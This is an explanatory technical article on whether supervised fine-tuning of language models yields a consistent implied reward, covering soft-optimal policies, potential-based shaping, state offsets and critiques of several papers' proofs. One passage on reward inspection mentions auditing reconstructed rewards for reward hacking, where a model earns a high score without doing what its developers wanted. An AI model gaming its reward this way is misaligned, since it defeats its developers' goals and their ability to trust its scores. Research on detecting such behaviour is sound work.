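# Whether supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations gives a language model a consistent reward

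## Fine-tuning on demonstrations and what a reward adds

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses for the model to imitate. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. SFT then trains it to answer questions and follow instructions. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "Where is the capital of the US?" paired with the response "Washington, DC". The responses typically come from human experts, but sometimes from a larger model that already answers well.

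Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses no reward, meaning a number for how good a response is, but a short calculation can derive one from the finished model's probabilities. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) challenges the conventional view that SFT learns only a way of responding. Researchers disagree about whether the derived reward is well defined and useful as it stands, and whether training needs an added term or constraint to make it so.

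### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns from rewards for its actions. RL describes step-by-step problems as Markov decision processes, which have states, actions, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and a reward. For a language model, the state s is the prompt plus every token generated so far. The action a is the next token, and the next state s' is s with a added to the end. The model is the policy π(a|s), which gives each possible next token a probability.

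Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give an example in which the policy can add up to two tokens to "The color of the sky". It first generates "is", which makes the next state "The color of the sky is", and then generates "blue". Generation stops when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or reaches the length limit. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines the end-of-sequence token as leading to a final state that no action can leave and that yields no further reward.

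Text generation is a simpler setting than driving or robotics, where most of the theory of imitation was developed. Once the model chooses a token, the resulting text is fully determined. The text also only grows, so the model can never return to an earlier state, and different sequences of tokens never lead to the same state. The possible responses to a prompt therefore form a tree, with the prompt at the root, a branch for every token and a leaf for every finished response. A demonstration is a single path from the root to a leaf. The tree is enormous. Llama 3, a model family from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which gives about 16 billion possible continuations of just two tokens.

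Sun and van der Schaar describe language generation as a decision process without a reward function, because the states, actions and transitions come with the text but the reward has to come from data.

### The loss function

A model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. SFT adjusts the model to make the negative logarithm of that product small:

L = −Σ log π(a_t|s_t)

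The sum runs over the tokens of the demonstrated response. If a model gives the first token of a two-token response a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.8, the response has probability 0.4 and the loss is 0.693 + 0.223, or about 0.92. Each state s_t contains the demonstrator's earlier tokens, not the model's, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes during training. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) summarises the effect as making the expert solution a likely completion of the prompt, token by token. The loss also gives every demonstrated token the same credit, as *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) points out, so in a worked arithmetic problem the digit that determines the answer gets the same credit as a comma.

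There is a second way to describe this objective. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution q lies from another, p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Write π_E for the demonstrator's policy. Averaged over the demonstrator's responses y to a prompt x, the SFT loss splits into two parts:

E[−log π(y|x)] = H(π_E) + KL(π_E‖π)

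The first part, H(π_E), is the entropy of the demonstrator, a measure of how varied its responses are. It does not depend on the model, so SFT can reduce the loss only by reducing the second part, the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the model. Researchers call this direction "forward" because the average is over the demonstrator's responses, not the model's. The loss is very large when the model gives almost no probability to something the demonstrator often writes. Zeng and colleagues note that a model trained this way tends to spread its probability over everything in the demonstrations, whereas the reverse direction would let it concentrate on a part of them. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising the loss reproduces the demonstrator's probabilities exactly.

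### Rewards, values and soft-optimal policies

A reward r(s,a) is a number assigned to choosing token a after text s, and the total reward of a response is the sum over its tokens. The reward may be nonzero only at the last token, as when a checker marks a finished answer right or wrong, or dense, with a separate value for each token.

A policy that maximises only total reward gains nothing from variety, so it could produce the same highest-scoring response to a prompt every time. People and language models vary their responses, so the theory adds an entropy bonus, which is larger when the policy's choices are more varied. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that this helps when modelling a human demonstrator, because poor choices count as random mistakes and no demonstration is impossible under the model. A policy that maximises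 expected reward plus entropy is called soft-optimal.

Two further quantities describe such a policy. The state value V(s) is the reward plus entropy that the soft-optimal policy can expect from text s onwards. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the reward for choosing token a now plus the value of the text that results. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) set out the relations among them for RL in general. For text, where the next state is certain, they take this form:

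Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), summing over all tokens a

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The value of a finished response is zero. In the third line, a token's probability grows exponentially with its Q-value, and V(s) is the amount subtracted from every Q-value to make the probabilities add up to one.

In the sentence about the sky, suppose the model has only two choices at each step. After "The color of the sky", it can write "is", for a reward of 0, or stop, for a reward of 1. After "is", it can write "blue", for a reward of 2, or "green", for a reward of 0, and the text then reaches its maximum length. The calculation works backward from the last token, where "blue" and "green" have Q-values of 2 and 0. The value of "The color of the sky is" is therefore log(e² + e⁰), about 2.13, and "blue" has a probability of 0.88. One step earlier, "is" has a Q-value of 0 + 2.13 and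 stopping has a Q-value of 1. The soft-optimal policy therefore writes "is" with probability 0.76, even though stopping has the larger immediate reward, because "is" can be followed by "blue".

The same relations run backwards, from a policy to a reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s') = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s')

For "is" this gives −0.28 + 2.41 − 2.13 = 0, which is the original reward. Without the two state values, the log-probability would rank the two opening tokens in the wrong order, because stopping has the higher reward but the lower probability.

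A language model's logits can be treated as Q-values. The model computes a logit, or raw score, for each token, then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials to get probabilities. A soft-optimal policy uses the same formula to get probabilities from Q-values. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) made this interpretation explicit for language models. The reward derived from it is the model's implied reward.

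Much of the literature uses a variant in which the policy maximises reward minus its KL divergence from a reference model, a fixed earlier version of the model. The aim is to improve the responses without letting the model drift far from what it already does. For whole responses, Zeng and colleagues give the solution as

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

where β sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model π_ref. The change is smaller than it looks. Adding β log π_ref(a|s) to the reward of each token turns the problem back into one of reward plus entropy, with β as the weight on entropy, and Rafailov and colleagues write their equations that way.

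RL derives a policy from a reward, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers from behaviour a reward under which that behaviour is optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) gave two reasons for doing this: to learn a skill from someone who has it, and to find out what a natural system is optimising. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) added the principle of maximum entropy, from which the soft-optimal form of the theory developed.

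### Why researchers want a reward from demonstrations

Copying the demonstrator's behaviour is enough for some purposes. One reason to learn a reward as well is that rewards are hard to write by hand. Gleave and Toyer mention that even fitting a peg into a hole from camera images needs a complicated reward function, and nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. Developers usually collect preference data instead, in which people compare two responses to the same prompt. They train a reward model on the comparisons and then train the language model against it, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Zeng and colleagues ask why existing methods learn rewards from comparisons and not from demonstrations, when the same statistical reasoning applies to both.

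One use for such a reward is to rank responses, whether they come from the policy or another source. Sun and van der Schaar describe how a system can generate several candidate responses at inference time and discard those with low scores.

A reward can also be used for further training. Imitation gives a model no signal about responses that no demonstrator wrote. Sun and van der Schaar argue that fine-tuning on worked mathematics may improve accuracy on familiar types of question but often fails to produce reasoning that carries over to others, and that a reward lets the model search for good solutions of its own. Li and colleagues stress that a reward for every token would also show which parts of a response deserve the credit. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) see rewards from demonstrations as a natural link to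 the RLHF stage that commonly follows SFT. These benefits depend on the reward being accurate for responses the demonstrations don't cover, because RL trains the model towards whatever scores highly, including responses that score highly by mistake.

A third use is inspection, which is the closest to Ng and Russell's interest in natural systems. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applies IRL to language models to reconstruct their training goals, and proposes the result as a tool for safety audits. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward, so that an auditor can see how uncertain the inferred reward is. *IR³* (2026) examines a reconstructed reward for signs of reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. This work mainly targets models trained with RLHF, where an explicit reward shaped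 the behaviour. Plain SFT uses no such reward, so there is none to recover. *IR³* also trains a separate reward network, on the ground that a reward tied to the policy's own log-probabilities is hard to break into parts. That objection also applies to the implied reward, which rearranges the model's outputs and adds no information to them.

### What "consistent" can mean

To say that fine-tuning gives a model a consistent reward can mean any of the following:

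- Existence: there is some reward for which the model's policy is soft-optimal.
- Determinacy: training settles which reward that is.
- Judgement: the reward scores unseen responses well.

(The phrase "reward consistency" has another use, in Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, for reward models that should give similar scores to adjacent prefixes of the same response.)

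Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always soft-optimal for some reward, though that reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. One can find such a reward by treating the model's logits as Q-values and computing r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s') at every point of the tree. Because no path in the tree returns to an earlier state, calculating from the leaves to the root gives exactly one solution for that reward, which is the original logits. The result holds even for a model with random weights, so it is not evidence that training has produced anything of value. Requiring a model to be soft-optimal for some reward rules out models only if the eligible rewards are restricted. IRL often restricts them. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the learner usually assumes some structure for the unknown reward, and a weighted sum of chosen features is a common choice.

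It is harder to say whether SFT determines a single reward, because the SFT loss depends only on the model's probabilities and many rewards fit the same probabilities. In practice, the differences among those rewards matter only if they affect something a user of the reward would notice.

Judgement has to be tested by experiment, usually by taking pairs of responses in which one is known to be better and counting how often the reward scores the better one higher. Neither of the other properties guarantees a good result. A method could single out exactly one reward that still scores fluent nonsense highly, even though no demonstrator would have written it. A good result does not require determinacy either. A reward that training leaves partly undetermined can rank two responses to the same prompt correctly if the undetermined part adds the same amount to both.

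## Why one fine-tuned model fits many rewards

Any language model is soft-optimal for infinitely many rewards. The SFT loss is the same for all of them, so fine-tuning does not select one. These rewards differ in how much credit they give each token, but under two assumptions they all rank the complete responses to a prompt in the same order.

### A reward for every choice of state values

Take a policy π that gives every available token a probability above zero. Language models do so automatically, because the softmax function, which converts logits into probabilities, never produces an exact zero. Then choose a number V(s) for every text s. The choice is free, except that finished responses must have V = 0. The policy π is soft-optimal for the reward

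r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s')

The proof starts from the Q-value of a token, r(s,a) + V(s'), which equals log π(a|s) + V(s). The token probabilities sum to one, so the exponentials of these Q-values sum to exp V(s). The log of that sum is V(s), so the chosen numbers are the state values for this reward. The soft-optimal probability of a token is exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), which equals π(a|s).

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves this for decision processes in general. For a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, each choice of state values corresponds to exactly one reward. The main theorem covers processes that run forever and discount later rewards. The paper also shows that the same ambiguity remains when a process stops after a fixed number of steps and the values at the end are given. This second case includes text with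 a length limit.

Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of n × k numbers. A policy has only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities at each state must add up to one. That leaves n numbers in the reward free, one per state, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also concludes. With Llama 3's vocabulary and responses of at most three tokens, one prompt leaves about 16 billion numbers free.

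Researchers had already met this freedom in reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help a system learn faster. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that, without discounting, the optimal policy stays the same if the reward added for moving from state s to state s' has the form Φ(s') − Φ(s), where Φ is an arbitrary function of the state called a potential. A robot that gets a bonus for each step towards its goal, and no penalty for a step away, can collect bonuses forever by walking in circles. If the bonus is a difference of potentials, the bonuses around any circle add up to zero. They also proved that any other kind of addition can make the learned policy suboptimal unless one knows more about the decision process.

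Two rewards that fit the same language model, with state values V₁ and V₂, differ only by a potential-based shaping term with Φ = V₁ − V₂. Li and colleagues therefore describe the reward behind a set of demonstrations as unique only up to potential-based shaping.

Entropy greatly reduces the ambiguity. If a demonstrator simply maximises reward, a constant reward explains any behaviour, since every action is equally good. A soft-optimal demonstrator reveals more, because its action probabilities depend on how much better one action is than another. Cao and colleagues prove that only one number per state, called the potential, then remains undetermined. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such results to more general state and action spaces over a fixed number of steps, with the potential set to zero at the end.

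### What the SFT loss leaves open

Adding a constant c, called a state offset, to all of a language model's logits at one prefix s changes neither the probabilities nor the SFT loss, because the softmax cancels it. But it does change the implied reward. The reward for every token that can follow s rises by c because its logit is higher. The reward for the token that leads to s falls by c because V(s), the log of the summed exponentials of the logits at s, also rises by c.

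SFT therefore trains the differences among the logits at a prefix but not their overall level. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is the model's probability for that token, minus one if it is the demonstrated token. These derivatives sum to zero over the vocabulary, so moving all the logits up or down together doesn't change the loss. The level can still drift during training because all prefixes share the same network weights, and the loss doesn't correct this drift.

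Wulfmeier and colleagues ran into this issue when they started learning Q-values from an existing language model's logits. They point out that only the differences among the logits have to be accurate at the start. The state values can be arbitrarily wrong, and further training then has to find the right offsets. They considered stabilising this stage with a KL term or with separate outputs for the state value and the differences, but needed neither in their experiments. Rafailov and colleagues mention the same free parameter and warn that values may not change smoothly along a response.

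The spare number can even represent something unrelated to reward. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) uses it to define an energy function (an unnormalised score) in a method for training models that generate one token at a time.

All this is compatible with Rafailov and colleagues' one-to-one match between rewards and Q-functions, because many sets of logits give the same policy and the SFT loss depends only on the policy. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* establishes a similar one-to-one match between next-token models and energy-based models. This match is also between functions, and it does not recover a unique function from the probabilities.

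### A worked example

Suppose a model answers a prompt with two tokens. It starts with "a" (probability 0.8) or "b" (0.2). After "a" it writes "c" or "d", each with probability 0.5. After "b" it can only write "e". The table gives the implied rewards for two of the three responses under different offsets.

| State offset | "a", then "c" | Total for "ac" | "b", then "e" | Total for "be" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
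| None (all V = 0) | −0.22, −0.69 | −0.92 | −1.61, 0 | −1.61 |
| 3 added after "a" | −3.22, 2.31 | −0.92 | −1.61, 0 | −1.61 |
| 1 added at the prompt | 0.78, −0.69 | 0.08 | −0.61, 0 | −0.61 |

In the first row, the implied reward of each token is its log-probability. In the second row, both logits after "a" are larger by 3. The model behaves as before and has the same loss on any demonstration, and "ac" still has a total of −0.92. But the credit within the response is different, because "a" changes from the better of its two tokens to a large mistake that "c" makes up for.

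The offset even reverses which opening token has the higher reward. "a" earns more than "b" without it (−0.22 against −1.61) but less with it (−3.22 against −1.61). The opening tokens' Q-values do not change, because they include the value of whatever follows. A policy therefore shows how good a token is with its consequences included, but not how much of that comes from the token's own reward. Cao and colleagues call separating immediate from future rewards the fundamental challenge of IRL.

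The two rewards can lead to different behavior when the rules change. Suppose every response now has to stop after one token. A demonstrator with the first reward would write "a" with probability 0.8, while one with the second would write "b" with probability 0.83. Cao and colleagues want to find the specific reward, not just any reward that fits, so that they can make this kind of prediction. They trace the concern to economics, where a model of people's past choices can fail once a new policy changes their circumstances.

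Setting V to zero everywhere, as in the first row, is an assumption about the demonstrator, even though it adds nothing to the log-probabilities. Under this assumption, the demonstrator expects the same from every unfinished text, so only the immediate reward affects the choice of token. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted demonstrator.

### Why the ranking of responses is fixed

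The totals in the table follow a general rule. Let s₀ be the prompt x, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the texts after each token, up to the finished response s_T. Adding up the implied rewards gives

Σ r(s_t,a_t) = Σ log π(a_t|s_t) + [V(s₀) − V(s₁)] + [V(s₁) − V(s₂)] + … + [V(s_{T−1}) − V(s_T)]

Every state value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. The last value is zero, and the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the response y:

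total implied reward = log π(y|x) + V(x)

Two responses to the same prompt have the same V(x), so the difference between their totals is the difference between their log-probabilities, whatever the offsets. In the table, "ac" scores 0.69 higher than "be" in every row because it is twice as likely (0.4 against 0.2). The implied reward therefore ranks complete responses to one prompt exactly as the model's likelihood does.

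Rafailov and colleagues show that with a reference model, the total becomes β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + V(x), so the ranking depends on how much more likely the response is under π than under the reference model. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so V(x) drops out of its loss. DPO therefore doesn't need the state values and can't determine them.

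Several other comparisons do depend on the offsets:

- Responses to different prompts. Someone who scores answers to thousands of questions and discards the lowest tenth would be sorting partly by V(x), which SFT leaves open.
- Unfinished responses. The total up to prefix s_t is the log-probability so far plus V(x) − V(s_t), and the last term does not cancel. A search procedure that drops weak partial answers could keep different ones under different offsets.
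- Tokens or steps within a response, as the second row of the table shows.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues which changes to a reward alter each object computed from it, so readers can check whether an ambiguity in the reward matters for a given use. The ambiguity here does not affect picking the best of several answers to one question, but it does affect assigning credit to the steps of a worked solution, unless some further rule fixes the state values.

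Further RL that maximises an implied reward plus the same entropy bonus cannot improve on the model's policy, because that policy is already soft-optimal for every implied reward. Without the entropy bonus, the optimum is a model that always writes the fine-tuned model's single most likely response. To gain more than that from an implied reward, a developer has to change the reward or change the objective in some other way.

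### The two assumptions

The telescoping identity requires that there is no discount and that finished responses have a value of zero.

With a discount factor γ below one, the reward becomes log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s'), so each state value between the prompt and the end leaves (1 − γ)V(s) in the total instead of canceling. In the example, with γ = 0.9, an offset of −10 after "a" lowers the total for "ac" by 1, from −0.92 to −1.92. That is below the −1.61 of "be", so the offset reverses the ranking even though it has no effect on the model. Discounting the rewards in the sum as well makes the state values cancel again, but the log-probabilities of later tokens then count for less, so the ranking is no longer by likelihood.

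A discount is useful in processes that never end because it keeps the total reward finite. Text generation always ends, and Rafailov and colleagues note that RLHF typically doesn't use a discount.

V is zero at the end of a response because no more reward can be earned after that point. If each finished response could have its own end value, subtracting those values could produce any ranking of the responses. Code that computes V from logits has to set the zero explicitly, because the network computes logits even for finished text. Wulfmeier and colleagues do this, and report that learning the end values instead did not improve performance in their setting.

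### Whether more data could settle the reward

Additional demonstrations make the estimate of the policy more accurate, but even a perfect estimate does not determine the state values. Cao and colleagues look for other evidence that would. Observing two agents who share a reward but have different discount rates, or who act in environments with sufficiently different transitions, can determine the reward up to a constant. Such evidence is hard to get for text, because the transition rule always adds the chosen token to the end and demonstration datasets are not sorted by how much the writers discounted later tokens.

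A second possibility is to assume that the reward for an action in a given state does not depend on the time step. In some processes with a fixed number of steps, this is enough to determine the reward up to a constant, because the agent returns to the same state with more or less time remaining and chooses differently. Text never returns to the same state, so the assumption does not determine the reward for a language model. Cao and colleagues' proof shows that if a process cannot return to its starting state, one can add a constant to all the rewards there without affecting any decision. For a language model, the starting state is the prompt. One can also add a constant to the rewards of all tokens that could follow a later prefix, then subtract it from the reward of the token that leads to that prefix.

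### Choosing the smallest reward

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, nevertheless claim that a language model's logits determine a unique reward. LC-ERD is a method for improving a model's reasoning with a reward computed from its own logits. They accept that two rewards with the same optimal policy can differ by a potential, but argue that the softmax fixes this potential because the probabilities must add up to one at every step. This supposedly leaves only the "unique minimal-norm reward", the one whose squared values are smallest overall.

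Normalisation does not remove this ambiguity, because in the example the probabilities after "a" add up to one with or without the offset of 3. Chen and colleagues say that the logits fix the state values "up to a constant", but the constant can differ at every prefix, and those constants are the whole ambiguity. Training does not fix the level of the logits either, because the entries of the loss gradient, derived in the same appendix, add up to zero at each prefix.

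Exactly one compatible reward has the smallest norm, but finding it takes an extra calculation. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) do this in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* for processes that never end and discount future rewards. They first estimate the demonstrator's policy by maximum likelihood, as SFT does. Then they find the compatible reward with the smallest average square, weighting each state and action by how often the demonstrator visits it. They describe the result as a chosen representative of the compatible rewards, and say that the ambiguity remains without an additional criterion.

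Without a discount, this rule gives "a" and "c" in the example tree a reward of 0.07 each, and "b" and "e" a reward of −0.28 each. No row in the table has these values, although all three rows come from logits that fit the policy perfectly. The rule also divides the low total of "be" evenly between its two tokens, so "e" gets the same low reward as "b" even though the model had no alternative to "e".

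Which reward is smallest depends on how size is measured. If each of the five tokens in the tree counts equally, regardless of how often the model writes it, the smallest reward gives 0.20 to "a" and 0.10 to "c". Other rules, such as the squared penalty on the implied reward that Wulfmeier and colleagues add to the loss during training, would give different answers. Choosing a rule makes the reward well defined, so two research groups can compute the same number, but it provides no evidence that the demonstrator had that reward.

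The mistake does little damage to LC-ERD as a training method, because the final reward adds a potential that contains V with the opposite sign, which cancels the state values. The remaining reward is the token's log-probability plus a term for how far the model has moved from a consensus among its own verified solutions, and neither part depends on the offsets.

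## The view that fine-tuning already learns a reward

Three papers from 2025 argue that SFT needs no added term to produce a reward, because minimising its loss already solves an IRL problem. Li, Vu and colleagues derive this from IQ-Learn, an IRL method that learns one Q-function and computes both the policy and the reward from it. Wang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, start from a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Li, Xu and colleagues, in *Generalist Reward Models*, extend the claim to pretrained models that have not been fine-tuned.

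The claim is stronger than saying that every language model is soft-optimal for some reward, which is true even of a model with random weights. If the SFT loss is an IRL objective, then when a model fits the demonstrations better, its implied reward also explains them better. Developers would then get a reward for every token from a model they already have, without collecting comparisons or training a second network. The policy and the reward would also come from a single loss, so developers would not have to balance the two.

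### From matching a demonstrator to learning Q

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, treat imitation as a matching problem. A policy's state-action distribution ρ_π gives the frequency with which it reaches each state and takes each action there. For a language model, this is how often it writes a given prefix and follows it with a given token. The aim is a policy whose distribution is close to the demonstrator's, ρ_E, and whose entropy H(π) is high:

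min_π d(ρ_π, ρ_E) − H(π)

To measure the distance d, take a reward r and compare the demonstrator's average total reward, E_E[r], with the policy's, E_π[r]. If the distributions differ, some reward produces a gap. The distance is the largest gap that any reward can produce, after subtracting a penalty ψ(r) that keeps rewards from growing without limit. Written out, the problem is

min_π max_r E_E[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r)

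Earlier methods trained a policy and a reward against each other, which Garg and colleagues describe as unstable and sensitive to small details of implementation. They reduce the problem to a single function in four steps:

1. Swap the minimum and the maximum. The expression is convex in ρ_π and concave in r, so the order does not affect the result. The reward now comes first and the policy responds to it.
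2. Substitute the soft-optimal policy. For a fixed reward, the best response maximises E_π[r] + H(π), so it is the soft-optimal policy.
3. Telescope the values. At each step, this policy's expected reward plus entropy equals V(s) minus the expected V(s'). Adding up the steps cancels every value except the first, so E_π[r] + H(π) comes to the average of V(s₀) over the prompts.
4. Replace the reward by Q(s,a) − V(s'). Every Q-function gives exactly one reward and every reward exactly one Q-function, so a search over Q covers all possible rewards.

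For a penalty of the form ψ(r) = E_E[g(r)], define φ(r) = r − g(r). The objective for text without a discount is then

J(Q) = E_E[Σ φ(Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_{t+1}))] − E[V(s₀)]

Training maximises J over Q alone. Garg and colleagues prove the steps for processes that never end and have a discount factor below one. For text of limited length, the one-to-one match in the last step also holds without a discount.

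### The SFT loss as the case without a penalty

Li, Vu and colleagues remove the penalty, which makes φ(r) equal to r. They call this a linear conjugate. The reward of each demonstrated token is log π(a_t|s_t) + V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}), so the values cancel along the demonstration:

J = Σ log π(a_t|s_t) + V(s₀) − V(s_T) − V(s₀) = Σ log π(a_t|s_t)

The last equality holds because a finished response has a value of zero. Averaged over the demonstrations, J is the SFT loss with its sign reversed, so maximising J minimises the loss (their Proposition 1).

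The proposition is correct, but the appendix has a gap. Li, Vu and colleagues drop the policy's own reward from the objective, arguing that it cancels at the solution, where ρ_π equals ρ_E. That would prove the formula only at the solution. The telescoping argument from Garg and colleagues fills the gap by proving the formula for every Q.

Nothing in the calculation is special to language. The values cancel along any path a demonstrator takes, whether through a text or through a room. In robotics, the counterpart of SFT is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to make the demonstrator's actions likely. Garg and colleagues criticise it for ignoring the sequential nature of the problem, because small errors build up once the policy leaves the states that the demonstrator visited. Yet their own objective turns into behavioural cloning as soon as the penalty is gone. (With a discount, it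 becomes a version in which later actions count for less.)

The penalty therefore distinguishes IQ-Learn from plain imitation. It applies to Q(s,a) − V(s'), which ties the logits at one prefix to the logits at the next. Without the penalty, the objective is a sum of separate terms, one for each prefix, and none depends on how the logits at different prefixes relate. Proposition 1 shows that SFT is a form of IRL, but this form adds nothing to SFT.

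Removing the penalty also removes the guarantee of a single answer. Garg and colleagues prove that the problem has a unique solution when the penalty is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as some parabola. Without a penalty, every choice of state offsets does equally well. The rewards may also become infinite, because most prefixes in a demonstration dataset occur only once. A flexible enough model can always improve J by moving the probability of the demonstrated token closer to one, which lowers the log-probabilities of all the alternatives without limit. Nothing in the objective prevents this, although in practice the network's shared weights and the end of training keep the rewards finite.

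### Whether a good policy guarantees a good reward

Li, Vu and colleagues go on to argue that the reward is at least as reliable as the policy. Their Theorem 2 is the inequality

‖r̂(π) − r\*‖ ≤ (1/μ) ‖ρ_π − ρ_E‖

Here r\* is the reward at the solution of the IRL problem, and r̂(π) is the reward that best separates the policy π from the demonstrator. The number μ measures the curvature of the penalty. If π behaves almost like the demonstrator, the right-hand side is small, so the reward error is also small.

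The theorem requires a strongly convex penalty, but Proposition 1 holds only without one. For SFT, μ is zero, so the bound is infinite. There is also no unique optimal reward from which to measure an error. Doubling a reward doubles the gap between the two distributions, so no reward separates them best unless they agree, in which case all rewards separate them equally well. Adding a small penalty would make the theorem applicable, but with μ = 0.01 the reward error could be 100 times the policy error, and the objective would no longer be the SFT loss.

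The proof also assumes that the policy at the solution matches the demonstrator exactly, which is a problem even with a penalty. At the best reward, r\*, the slope of the penalty equals the difference between the policy's distribution and the demonstrator's. An exact match makes that difference zero, so r\* has to be the reward with the lowest penalty. If the penalty is the squared size of the reward, r\* is zero for every token, whoever the demonstrator is. But a policy that is soft-optimal for a zero reward gives every possible response the same probability, which no human demonstrator does. The assumption is therefore false in this case, because the penalised solution is a compromise between fitting the demonstrator and keeping the reward small.

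Measuring the policy error from that compromise instead of from the demonstrator repairs the inequality. The repaired version still concerns r̂(π), which for a squared penalty is proportional to the difference in frequencies, ρ_E − ρ_π. Li, Vu and colleagues train on a different reward, computed from log-probabilities.

### A reward relative to a half-trained checkpoint

The simplest reward to take from an SFT model is log π_SFT(a|s), which sets all the state values to zero. Li, Vu and colleagues give a good argument that this choice is harmless for their purpose. They use REINFORCE, an RL algorithm that samples responses and changes the probability of each token in proportion to the total reward from that token onwards. Including the state values changes this total by an amount that depends only on the prefix, which doesn't affect the average update. The part of the reward that SFT leaves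 undetermined therefore affects only the noise in training.

The log-probability has another defect. It is never positive, so each extra token can only lower the total. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a response of 10 tokens scores −6.9 and one of 100 tokens scores −69.3. A policy trained to maximise this score learns to stop early. Their solution is to subtract the log-probability under a reference model:

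r̂(s,a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_ref(a|s)

The reference is a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, taken after SFT had used half of its samples. A token's reward is positive if the second half of training made the token more likely and negative if it made it less likely. Li, Vu and colleagues interpret the reward as the competence the model gained in that period. They choose the midpoint because an early checkpoint is so weak that the rewards become large and noisy, while a late one differs little from the final model.

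They illustrate the result with a word problem about a worker who earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that rate for overtime. In a correct solution, they changed the overtime multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 and adjusted the later arithmetic to match. The reward fell sharply at the wrong digit and was also lower for the final answer, but it hardly changed for most other tokens. This is a single example, but it shows credit being assigned to individual tokens, which a reward for whole responses cannot do.

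The checkpoint reward ranks the responses to a prompt by how much their likelihood rose after the checkpoint, whereas the reward from Proposition 1 ranks them by their likelihood under the final model, whatever the offsets. In the earlier tree of two-token responses, where the final model gives "ac" a probability of 0.4 and "be" 0.2, suppose the half-trained model gave them 0.45 and 0.1. "ac" is still twice as likely as "be" under the final model, but its checkpoint reward is −0.12, while that of "be" is 0.69. A different checkpoint could reverse the order again, so the ranking of complete responses depends on the choice of reference model.

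Subtracting the reference also does not remove the reward's dependence on length. If the reference gives each token a probability of 0.48 instead of 0.5, the long response now scores higher than the short one, 4.1 to 0.4. More generally, when the SFT model writes the text itself, the expected reward at each prefix is the KL divergence from π_SFT to π_ref, which is never negative, so additional tokens add to the score on average.

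Li, Vu and colleagues offer a guarantee that gains on this reward carry over to the true one. The guaranteed improvement is the gain on r̂ minus 2H times the largest error in r̂ on any token, where H is the maximum length. In their experiments H is 1,024, so an error of 0.01 on one token is enough to lower the guaranteed improvement by about 20. The largest error is likely to be far greater than 0.01, because it is taken over every token in every possible text.

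### The route through total variation

Wang and colleagues also begin by matching state-action distributions, but they replace the entropy bonus with a pull towards the base model:

min_π D_f(ρ_π‖ρ_E) + β KL(π‖π_ref)

They argue that rewarding entropy over the whole vocabulary could damage the language ability that the base model acquired in pretraining. D_f stands for any of the f-divergences, a family of distances between distributions that includes the KL divergence. Each has a companion function f\*, its convex conjugate, which turns the distance into a search over rewards. After swapping the minimum and maximum and solving for the policy, as in IQ-Learn, the objective is

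max_r E_E[−f\*(−r)] − E[V(s₀)]

Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, is the choice that leads to SFT. Wang and colleagues give its conjugate as f\*(t) = t, so the first term is the demonstrator's average reward. They write the reward as β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus the value of the prompt minus the value at the end. The prompt's value cancels, and the reference model and the end value are constants, so only β log π(y|x), the SFT objective, remains.

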